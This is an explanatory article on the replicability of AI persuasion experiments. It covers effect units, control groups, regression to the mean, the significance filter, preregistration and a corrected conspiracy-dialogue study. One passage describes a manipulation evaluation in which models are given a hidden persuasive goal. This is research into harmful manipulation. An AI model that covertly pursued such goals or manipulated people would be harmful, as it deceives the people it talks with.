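# Do the measured persuasion effects of language models replicate across samples, platforms, countries and model versions?

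## How AI persuasion is measured and what it means for a result to replicate

Research on AI persuasion studies whether a conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what people believe, prefer or do. Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments inside online surveys. Participants, usually paid, state their view on a topic, chat for a few minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and state their view again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of these experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 British political issues. The average persuasive condition moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

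A shift in opinion measured among paid British participants in early 2025 may or may not reappear among American voters a year later, with a newer model and a different topic. This matters outside psychology because companies and governments already use such trials to judge how dangerous a model is.

### One trial from start to finish

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and the survey software then randomly assigned each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group had an overt persuasive conversation, a chat inside the survey with a model instructed to persuade them of an assigned position. They had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten; the average chat lasted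 seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the position again. In one study, the team recontacted participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

The persuasion effect is the average difference in a belief, attitude or action between the people whom chance put in the persuasive group and the people whom chance put in the control group:

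persuasion effect = mean final rating (treatment) − mean final rating (control)

Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise, even though that rating does not appear in this formula. Most of the spread in final ratings comes from differences that existed before the conversations, which an analyst can subtract. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of spoken conversations, the two ratings in the control group correlated at 0.94. If ratings are that stable in both groups, adjusting for the first removes about 88% of the variance in the second (0.94 squared), which improves precision as much as having eight or nine times as many participants.

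Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but attrition, the loss of participants after assignment, biases the estimate if different kinds of people leave each group. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some sign that the losses were uneven. When they reran the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, their main results held.

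Studies use the term "control group" for different conditions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the control group a chat with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control participants, a quarter of the sample, talked about travel. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), the control participants turned over cards that argued for one side. Comparison with a neutral chat measures the effect of persuasion against no persuasion, while comparison with one-sided cards measures the effect of the model against another persuasive message, which is a harder test and usually gives a smaller number. When Akbulut and colleagues pooled their health experiments from three countries, participants whose model had a hidden goal but no instruction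 to use manipulative tactics were less likely to strengthen their initial preference than participants who read the cards. The experiments had no group that went without any argument, so this result does not show that the model had no influence.

### The same result in three units

Suppose participants in a trial rate a housing policy on a 100-point scale, and the average rating is 50 in the control group and 60 in the treatment group. The persuasion effect is 10 points. To compare it with a study that used a five-point scale, researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. A standard deviation of 25 is realistic for a 100-point scale, because initial attitudes in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had standard deviations of 25 to 26. The standardised effect is then 10 ÷ 25, or 0.40 SD.

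A politician would rather know how many people changed sides. If everyone above 50 counts as a supporter and answers roughly follow a bell curve (only roughly, because a real scale stops at 0 and 100), the 10-point effect raises support from 50% to 66%. The other two rows below keep the same effect and each change one thing.

| Invented trial | Control mean | Treatment mean | SD of ratings | Effect in points | Effect in SD | Share in support |
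|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split opinion | 50 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 50% to 66% |
| Unpopular policy | 30 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 21% to 34% |
| Opinions closer together | 50 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 50% to 75% |

An average shift of 10 points can mean 13, 16 or 25 extra supporters per hundred people, depending on how many started just below the midpoint, so the average alone isn't enough to calculate the share of people who became supporters.

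*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one result in all three forms. A single overt conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. On one of the three questions behind that index, recoded as support or no support, the shift was 21 percentage points. If attitudes were normally distributed, a shift of 0.36 SD would change support by at most 14 percentage points.

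Both teams led by Hackenburg report their effects in "percentage points", meaning points on the agreement scale, so an effect of 10 percentage points does not mean that one person in ten switched sides. Effects reported in standard deviations can also mislead, because the standard deviation depends on who is in the sample. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, first published an effect of 16.8 points as 1.15 SD, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same effect would have been 0.67 SD. Their standard deviation was probably small partly because they kept only people who already believed a conspiracy theory, and people who all start on one side of a scale differ less from each other.

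Akbulut and colleagues use a fourth unit, the odds ratio. In the first row of the table, the odds of support rise from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, an odds ratio of about 1.9. This is easy to misread as "almost twice as many supporters".

### Why believers need a control group

Costello and colleagues included people in their analysis only if they rated their chosen conspiracy theory above 50. This makes sense because people cannot be talked out of a belief they do not hold, but it also means that ratings will tend to fall even without any persuasion.

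A rating is partly a settled view and partly the accident of the moment, such as a bad mood, a misread word or a slip of the mouse. People who score high on a given day include some whose accidents pushed them up. Ask again and those accidents will not repeat, so the group's average drifts back towards the average of everyone. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the spread of answers stays the same, the expected second score is

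overall mean + r × (first score − overall mean)

where r is the correlation between the two ratings. Take a population that averages 45 and a screened group that averages 75. With r at 0.94, the screened group will average about 73 the second time, a fall of nearly 2 points. At a follow-up some weeks later, when r might be 0.7, it will average 66. A trial without a control group would report that fall of 9 points as persuasion.

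Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, deliberately produced an effect of this kind. Thirteen students rated 280 faces for attractiveness, then learned that their peers' average rating was on the screen but hidden from them. Half an hour later they rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that the students had conformed to the hidden ratings. The program had mostly set those ratings below the students' high scores and above their low ones, and both had drifted toward the middle. Once Yu and Chen matched the faces on their first rating, the conformity disappeared. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, describe the same problem in medicine, where people in the control groups of brief counselling trials often cut their drinking too. They followed 967 people in New Zealand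 for six months and found that the change in drinking scores was negatively related to the starting score.

A randomised control group removes the problem because both groups passed the same screen and drift back by the same amount, so subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels the drift. This regression was a small part of the change in the two main studies of Costello and colleagues. In the figures first published, belief fell by 1% and 3% of its starting level in the control groups, and by 21% and 19% after a persuasive chat.

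The same caution applies to any subgroup chosen by its first rating. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, but some of them would have crossed the midpoint anyway. The 16.5-point gap between initial opponents who talked to an AI and those who talked to human persuaders is more reliable, because both groups had the same chance to drift.

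A neutral control chat does not account for participants guessing which answer the researchers hope for, which they can do after ten minutes of hearing one side but not after talking about autumn leaves. When Velez and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant was trying to persuade them, ratings were 1.55 SD higher for the overt chat than for the placebo chat. Some of a measured effect could therefore be politeness, and researchers cannot determine how much from the standard design.

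### Who takes part

Most trials use crowdworker samples, made up of people who do short paid tasks through a platform such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Others use similar samples from opt-in panels, where a survey company invites people from a list of volunteers until it has filled quotas for traits such as age, sex and race. Quotas make a sample resemble the country's population on those traits, but they don't ensure a match on others, such as patience for a long argument with a chatbot.

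In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list or a population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. They can then draw statistical conclusions about everyone on the list, provided that enough of those selected agree to take part. Recruitment from voter files, the state lists of registered American voters, also starts from a broad list, but the resulting sample may be narrower. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. This sample is valuable because it reached people outside the usual survey platforms, but it was limited to those willing to answer an email about a months-long chatbot study.

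Even in an unrepresentative sample, random assignment gives a sound estimate of the effect for the people who took part. The estimate is wrong for other people only when the sample is unusual in a moderator, a characteristic that makes the effect larger or smaller. Trust in AI is a plausible moderator, since Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted generative AI more. If a chat moved trusting people by 14 points and distrustful people by 6, the same model and script would have an average effect of 12 points on a platform where three quarters of participants are trusting and 8 points in a country where one quarter are.

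### Recomputing, repeating and extending a result

"Does it replicate?" covers three questions, and a study can pass one and fail another.

Recomputation means obtaining the published numbers again from the same data and code. It tests record-keeping and can fail because of mundane errors. Meagan Phelan, in a news release for the publisher of *Science*, reported that a public dataset for the conspiracy study contained extraneous rows from a code-merging error, and that the screening rules differed between the article and the analysis. The headline reduction of about 20% stands in the data record that Costello and colleagues corrected in September 2026.

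Replication means repeating a study with new participants and, as nearly as possible, the same procedure. To test whether an effect generalises, researchers deliberately change something, such as the population, country, model or topic, and check whether the effect holds.

Terms for these distinctions vary. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls recomputation "computational reproducibility". The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* adds "robustness", which means testing the same data with other defensible analyses. Recomputation is often impossible because the data and code are unavailable. According to the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, a 2026 project on 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences found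 that most papers shared neither, but that most results could be reproduced when authors had supplied both.

Even a simple replication needs a rule for what counts as success. Suppose a first trial finds an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 2 (the typical size of the chance error), which takes about 310 people per group when ratings have a standard deviation of 25. A second trial of the same size finds 6 points. Both estimates are well above zero, so the effect exists. The second estimate is 40% smaller, but the 4-point gap has a standard error of 2.8, so chance alone could have produced it. A third trial, with 35 people per group, also finds 6 points, but with a standard error of 6. Its result cannot rule out zero, but it would be wrong to call it a failed replication. Reporting the size of an effect and its margin of error is more useful than a verdict of "replicated" or "not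 replicated", which hides most of this information.

AI trials are also harder to repeat exactly than studies of fixed messages such as leaflets. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most studies treat the model as a stable, uniform stimulus, although every reply depends on what the participant has just written and the researcher controls only a short prompt. A second team can at most use the same model version, meaning one particular release together with its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under) and settings, and sometimes even that is impossible.

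Each part of a study's design can change the estimate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to rely on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told models just to be persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues ran their tasks in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and Indian participants differed from the other two groups in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, these compared how often people changed their views or acted, not how much the model added over the cards. The topic and the outcome measured also matter, since agreeing with a petition on a slider takes less commitment than signing it.

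Studies usually differ in several ways at once. Before their main study, Velez and colleagues tested a single conversation about basic income on Prolific and measured effects of 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with another. The voters in the main study moved by 0.36 SD. They were recruited from a different source, but they had also used the team's own assistant for twelve weeks by then, so the gap can't be attributed to the platform alone.

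### From a trial to a judgement about risk

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wrote their paper partly to explain the methods behind the manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that accompanied the model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took part in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* says the aim was to identify real risks instead of relying on speculation. Such measurements matter more because the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethics board would let researchers cause significant harm in order to measure it, so they measure petition signatures, small donations or ratings on a slider, and the harm has to be inferred from those results.

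That argument generalises from tr
ial results, which can overstate or understate persuasion outside the trial. Survey trials can overstate it because they guarantee that every treated participant has the persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues instead had an everyday assistant insert arguments where they fitted, and eight weeks of use moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of one overtly persuasive chat. But trials can also understate what a determined company could do, since most use a prompt on an ordinary model and a company could train one specifically to persuade. The model tested may also change while keeping the same product name. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 8.6 points for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o and 11.8 points for the March 2025 release.

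## Why repeated experiments find smaller effects, and what preregistration prevents

If a second team repeated a published experiment exactly, it would on average find a smaller effect than the first team reported. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it happens even when everyone is careful and honest. Two persuasion trials can disagree for this reason, as well as because one used a newer model or a different platform.

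### From a noisy estimate to an inflated one

A trial's estimate is the true effect plus a chance error, which depends on who signed up and which group they landed in. These errors cancel out across all the trials researchers run, but not across the trials people read about, because journals, authors and readers favour statistically significant results. By the usual convention, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing. Trials whose errors inflate the estimate reach significance more often than trials whose errors shrink it, so significant estimates are too large on average.

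Suppose a chatbot's true effect is 0.20 SD, and many teams each test it on 100 treated people and 100 controls. With n people per group and no adjustment for first ratings, the standard error is about √(2/n), or 0.14 SD here. An estimate has to exceed 0.28 SD, more than the true effect, to be significant. About 29% of the teams will get a significant result (this percentage is the trial's power), and their estimates will average 0.37 SD. If only those teams publish, and someone then repeats the trial with 2,000 people per group, the new estimate will be close to 0.20 SD. Readers may conclude that the effect has faded or that the new participants are harder to persuade, even though the true effect is the same.

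| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | over 99.9% | 0.20 |

The last column follows from a result by van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. Leaving out the rare significant results that point the wrong way, it comes to

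average significant estimate = true effect + SE × φ(1.96 − true effect/SE) / power

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Dividing this average by the true effect gives what Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the exaggeration ratio, and van Zwet and Cator proved that it always falls as power rises. They also proved that confidence intervals suffer. When power is below 50%, a 95% interval around a significant estimate contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. For the trials with 50 people per group, it does so about 84% of the time.

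Statisticians correct inflated estimates by pulling each one towards zero, and noisy ones more strongly. If true effects in a field typically lie within about 0.2 SD of zero, the published estimate of 0.37 SD falls to about 0.25, while an estimate from 2,000 people per group hardly changes. The correction depends on how accurate the guess about typical effects is. Confusingly, it is also called shrinkage, the same word used for the drop in measured effects that it is meant to prevent.

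Low power is common outside AI research. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the median power of a set of medical trials at 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) reports median power of about 10% across more than 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 articles. By the same calculation, significant results at 10% power would overstate the effect by a factor of about 3.7, and four or five in every hundred would have the wrong sign.

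Such weak tests should mostly come out non-significant, but *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 90% of the 3,066 claims in 200 papers rested on significant results. The two samples of papers differ, but these figures are hard to reconcile without a great deal of selection at some stage.

### How exposed are AI persuasion trials?

The filter barely distorts the headline effects of the large trials. The second study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) aimed for about 10,000 participants, with 1,000 in each of eight treatment groups and 2,000 in the control group. In a trial like that, an effect of 0.20 SD would be more than five standard errors from zero, so almost every such trial would pass the filter. Adjusting for first ratings helps smaller trials as well. *Toward Meaningful Transparency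 for AI Chatbots* planned its sample on the assumption that first ratings would explain 45% of the variance in the outcome. In the example with 100 people per group, an adjustment that good would raise power from 29% to 48% and lower the average significant estimate from 0.37 to 0.29 SD.

If a trial compares two versions of a chatbot whose true effects differ by 0.05 SD, with 1,000 people assigned to each, it has only 20% power to detect that difference. Estimates that reach significance will average about 0.11 SD, more than twice the true difference. So the evidence that chatbots persuade can be solid even when the same dataset gives badly inflated estimates of the differences between models, prompts or types of voter.

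Singling out the best condition also exaggerates its effect, even without a significance test. If all eight treatment groups in the political action study had the same true effect, the best-looking group would still beat the average by about 0.045 SD by chance, before any adjustment for covariates.

A power calculation also depends on a guess about the size of the effect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans* (2025) describes a planned sample of 1,050 people, enough for 90% power if the true effect is about 0.27 SD. Its assumptions came from pilot data. If that guess is right, significant estimates will be about 6% too high on average. If the true effect is half as large, power drops to roughly 37% and they will be about 63% too high. Van Zwet and Cator warn against relying on pilots because a small pilot that reached significance has probably overestimated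 the effect.

*The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) argues that the same mistake makes people too confident that a result will replicate. Someone who plans an identical trial using the published effect of 0.37 will calculate a 74% chance of reaching significance, when the real chance is 29%. Someone who uses 0.37 to size a new trial for 80% power will recruit about 115 people per group and have 33% power. Detecting the true effect of 0.20 with 80% power takes about 390 people per group.

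### Testing whether two results differ

Many discussions of replication use a poor test, which is whether the original and the repeat are both significant. Two sound trials of the same real effect, each with 29% power, will both be significant only 9% of the time. A repeat can also be significant even if its effect is much smaller than the original's, because a large enough trial can detect even a very small effect.

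It is better to test the difference between the two estimates directly:

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two standardised effects, and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between them. Three invented pairs of trials show how the two tests can give different results.

| Original effect (SE) | Repeat (SE) | Both significant? | z for the difference |
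|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.14) | No | 0.9 |
| 0.37 (0.14) | 0.06 (0.014) | Yes | 2.2 |
| 0.50 (0.20) | 0.12 (0.03) | Yes | 1.9 |

In the first pair, the repeat counts as a failure although the two results are quite compatible. In the second, it counts as a success although the effect shrank by more than 80%. The last pair shows that the difference test makes imprecise originals harder to refute than precise ones. The original was so imprecise that a repeat finding an effect a quarter as large doesn't significantly contradict it.

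### When there are more than two studies

The difference test assumes that both studies aim at one true effect. This is doubtful when they use different countries, topics or model versions, and the random-effects model drops the assumption. It treats the observed effect in study i as

dᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is the distance between this study's own true effect and that average, and eᵢ is chance error. The variance of the u terms, written τ², is the between-study variance, and it measures heterogeneity, the real variation that would remain if every study were enormous.

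Two summaries come out of this model. I² is the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain, roughly τ² / (τ² + SE²) when the studies are of similar size. The prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall:

95% prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ)²)

with t about 2.3 when there are ten studies.

Suppose ten trials each have 800 people per group, and so a standard error of 0.05 SD. Their average effect is 0.30 SD and τ is 0.15 SD. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.20 to 0.40, but the prediction interval for the effect in a new setting runs from −0.06 to 0.66. The next country or model could therefore plausibly show no effect, or one twice the average. Papers should report the prediction interval more often, because it is the relevant one for judging whether a result will carry over to a new setting.

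I² is the share of the spread in results that chance error doesn't explain, not the amount by which effects vary. In this example it is 90%. With 90 people per group and the same τ, it would be 50%, because chance error would make up more of the spread. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an I² of 76% for comparisons of AI with human persuaders. This shows that the results differ by more than chance, but a reader needs τ to know how much the effects vary.

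An average can also agree with an original study while individual sites do not. *Mixture priors for replication studies* (Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues, 2024) uses results from three of the twenty laboratories that repeated a classic psychology experiment for Many Labs 3. On a transformed correlation scale, the original effect was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.06. The University of Toronto found 0.29, Montana State University 0.25 and Ashland University −0.18. Pooling the three as if they shared one true effect gives 0.14, which is not significantly different from the original on the difference test (z = 0.9). But Ashland's result differs from the original by 3.1 standard errors, and I² for the three sites is 83%. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues chose these sites to illustrate different degrees of variation, so the 83% does not describe all twenty.

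*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is at the other extreme. Its two experiments tested short warnings about AI persuasion, which cut the persuasion effect by an average of 48%. The 32 separate estimates behind that average varied somewhat less than chance would predict, perhaps because warnings tested side by side shared a comparison group. Because all the estimates came from one team, their agreement is weaker evidence that the result generalizes than the same agreement between 32 teams would be.

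### How often published findings hold up

A 2015 project that tried to replicate 97 psychology findings obtained a significant result in the same direction for 36% of them. The rate was about 61% in a later project on economics experiments and about 62% in one on social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. In all three projects, the new effects were roughly 50% to 60% as large as the originals.

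The largest recent replication effort, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, covered 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual test, a statistically significant effect in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, equivalent to a drop from about 0.5 SD to 0.2 SD in a comparison of two equal-sized groups. Across the project's 13 definitions of success, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The most generous definition pools the original result with the repeat, so the original counts as evidence for its own replication. The strictest requires the original estimate to fall inside the repeat's confidence interval, which is very narrow when the repeat has a large sample.

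*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match for AI persuasion research because it also relied on paid online participants. The researchers looked at social science experiments on Mechanical Turk that *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018, found 41 that they could repeat, and took one significant result from each. Then 162 social scientists traded in a real-money market on which results would replicate. The team tried to replicate the 12 results with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the rest.

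The repeat experiments used the same platform and sample restrictions as the originals, with samples large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. Planning for a smaller effect guards against the inflation described above. For the invented trial with a published effect of 0.37 SD, this rule gives about 350 people per group and roughly 75% power to detect the true effect of 0.20 SD. The average sample was 292 people in the originals and 1,018 in the repeats.

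Fourteen of the 26 results replicated, or 54%, though with so few studies the confidence interval runs from 33% to 73%. The average effect fell from 0.56 SD to 0.25 SD, 45% of its original size. The 12 results that failed to replicate had almost no effect the second time, about 3% of the original on average. The 14 that replicated kept 70% of their original effect, but this figure is slightly too high because results had to pass a second significance test to count as replicated. Real effects therefore shrank by around a third even though the platform and design stayed the same.

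The traders predicted fairly well which findings would replicate. Ten of the 12 they rated highest did, compared with 4 of the 12 they rated lowest. When Holzmeister and colleagues replaced the significance criterion with a test of the difference between the original and replication estimates, the number of successful replications rose only from 14 to 15. But 9 of the 26 studies changed category, four from success to failure and five from failure to success.

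Cutting every AI persuasion estimate by 55% on this evidence would be a mistake, because the original experiments averaged fewer than 300 people, while the largest AI trials have thousands in each comparison. A cut of about that size is more reasonable for small early trials and for subgroup findings, where even a large trial has few people to compare. The project also did not test whether effects differ across platforms or countries, because it kept the recruitment source and design fixed.

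### Recomputing from the original data

Researchers can also test a result by reanalyzing the original data. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, did this for 79 economics and 31 political science articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Independent researchers could recompute about 85% of the results. When they made other reasonable choices, such as using different control variables or a different sample, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The share was lowest, at 45%, when they redefined the outcome variable.

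The median effect in these reanalyses was 99% of the published one. Effects halve when studies are repeated with new participants but barely change when the original data are reanalyzed. This suggests that arithmetic mistakes cause little of the shrinkage, and that selection and real differences between studies cause most of it. The comparison is rough, because most of the 110 articles were not experiments.

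Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies they examined, including large numbers of duplicated observations and mislabelled treatment variables. A result can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong, because rerunning faulty code gives the same wrong number. More experienced teams found results to be less robust, which suggests that the other teams missed problems. Error rates are probably higher elsewhere, since the sample came from journals with strict sharing rules.

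The published test statistics in these articles also clustered just above the threshold for significance, and the cluster disappeared in the reanalyses. Changing the analysis would blur any such cluster to some extent, but the cluster is also what one would expect if some authors had chosen, from several defensible analyses, one that gave a significant result.

### What preregistration fixes

A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, sample and analysis, made before the researchers see the outcomes. It limits three kinds of freedom that can lead researchers to report noise as a finding.

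The first is the choice of outcome. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured six outcomes. If a treatment affected none of six unrelated outcomes, at least one would still reach significance 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶), and a team could make that one its paper's main result. For the paper's first study, the researchers committed in advance to report the main effect on all six.

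Exclusions are harder for outsiders to judge. In a chat trial, researchers have to decide whether to exclude people who typed one-word replies, left early or got a refusal from the model. Dropping treated participants who hardly engaged removes the people whom the chat would have moved least, while similar people stay in the control group. This raises the estimated effect even if the researchers meant well. Writing the exclusion rule in advance stops a team from trying several and keeping the one that gives the largest effect, though the chosen rule can still bias the estimate.

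Researchers can also decide when to stop collecting data based on the results so far. If they test a treatment that has no effect at five evenly spaced points during data collection and stop as soon as the result is significant, their risk of a false positive is about 14%, although each test alone has a 5% risk. Fixing the sample size in advance or planning a correction for the repeated tests prevents this problem.

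A preregistered plan also makes null results more informative. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* registered equivalence bounds, the range within which an effect would be treated as negligible. With 1,500 participants, the study had a calculated 89% chance of confirming equivalence if the true effect was zero. Without bounds fixed in advance, researchers can call any non-significant result "no effect", however imprecise the estimate.

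Researchers who preregister a study can still explore their data. The first of the two political action studies included exploratory analyses of how attitudes relate to behaviour and of the role of information. The team then preregistered the same analyses for the second study, which used new participants. This sequence is more convincing than either a rigid plan or an unplanned discovery, because the researchers tested their ideas on new data.

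### What it leaves untouched

Preregistration does not make a sample broader. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* and both political action studies were preregistered, and all three recruited participants through Prolific. Preregistration also does not increase statistical power. If 100 teams preregister the small trial from the first example and only the significant results appear in print, the published effects will still average 0.37 SD instead of 0.20 SD.

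Preregistration also doesn't prevent coding errors, because a plan describes the intended analysis and the error is in the code that carries it out. The merging error that Costello and colleagues corrected in 2026 is an example. Finding such errors requires shared data and code, and someone willing to rerun the analysis.

Unpublished studies are the hardest problem to fix, because a team can register five trials and write up only two. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* states that its two experiments, with 3,208 participants in total, are the only ones the team has run on the question. Few papers include such a statement, which is useful but can't cover experiments that other teams abandoned. Registered reports offer more protection because a journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan, before any data exist, so the result can't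 influence the decision.

How well AI persuasion research follows these practices is unclear, because there seems to be no published count of how many trials had a preregistered plan or how many departed from it. Several of the larger trials were preregistered, including the four this section uses as examples of sample planning and warnings. For their meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues recorded each study's model, topic and recruitment source, but not whether it was preregistered. Holzmeister and colleagues describe the general evidence that preregistration makes findings more credible as still limited. They posted a plan for each of their own 26 replications and afterwards listed every deviation from it. Until AI persuasion trials routinely do the same, readers of a preregistered trial have reason to compare its plan with the paper.

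## Conspiracy-belief dialogues: the original study, its correction and its repeats

Costello and colleagues published their conspiracy study in *Science* in September 2024 and have since corrected it. Researchers have also run at least ten other experiments with the same kind of conversation. In all of them, a short chat with a model lowered belief in a conspiracy theory. The size of the effect is less certain. The original authors took part in all but two of the ten experiments.

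The finding drew attention because many psychologists thought conspiracy beliefs serve needs that evidence does not address, such as the need to feel certain or unique. Earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 SD, according to a meta-analysis that Costello and colleagues cite. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of those attempts presented arguments against one chosen theory to crowdworkers who may never have believed it.

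### The original experiments

Participants came from Connect, CloudResearch's crowdworker platform, with quotas to match the US population on traits such as age, gender and race. Each person described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). This method lets people name a theory they actually believe, but the statement being rated differs from one participant to the next.

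The survey software then randomly assigned about 60% of the first study's participants to a conversation in which the model argued against their theory. The model received their stated reasons and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" them. The others talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

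In the first study, in January 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. Even in this trial, the most successful one, nearly three quarters of treated believers were still undecided or leaned toward belief after the chat.

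The second study followed in February and March. The first study had asked people to rate 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have influenced their answers, so the team dropped that list. It also asked less directly for a "conspiracy theory", disabled pasting to stop participants from submitting text written by a chatbot, and used a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had since released. The effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7), 27% smaller than in the first study. On the difference test from the previous section, z is about 2.3, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. Because the team changed several things at once, no one can tell which of them mattered.

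Costello and colleagues contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months. At two months, 529 people responded, and dropout was similar in both groups. Their belief had not changed significantly since the end of the chat. When the team assumed that people missing from the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on political attitudes faded much more, with only about 40% of the immediate effect remaining after a month.

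There is less evidence on behaviour. Treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but their intentions to join a protest did not change significantly. The only action the study measured directly was signing a petition, and that measure failed. GPT-4 Turbo was supposed to write a petition against each participant's theory, but it invited one person who thought the government was hiding aliens to sign a call for more openness about aliens. Crowdworkers checked 404 of the petitions, and a majority of raters judged only 49% of them to oppose the theory. The team discarded the results.

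### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice of possible problems that editors publish while they investigate. The study had won a prize from the journal's publisher that February, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The authors had alerted the journal in May after learning that some published values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. According to Phelan's summary, their analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public data.

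Some of the problems are visible in the accepted manuscript's participant counts. Costello and colleagues reported 1,553 participants in the second study, but their gender counts add up to 1,407. The missing 146 people are 9.4% of the sample, which is also the share who said the model had summarised their belief inaccurately. The team wrote that it had excluded those people, so the 1,553 probably still included them. In the first study, subtracting the listed exclusions from the 1,190 people who started leaves 753, while the manuscript reports 774. The two reported samples total 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190 believers.

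Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data on 29 September 2026. The old and new figures compare as follows.

| | As first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after screening, first study | 774 | 748 |
| Participants after screening, second study | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Believers mentioned in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Average reduction in belief | about 20% | about 20% |
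| Effect still present after | 2 months | 2 months |

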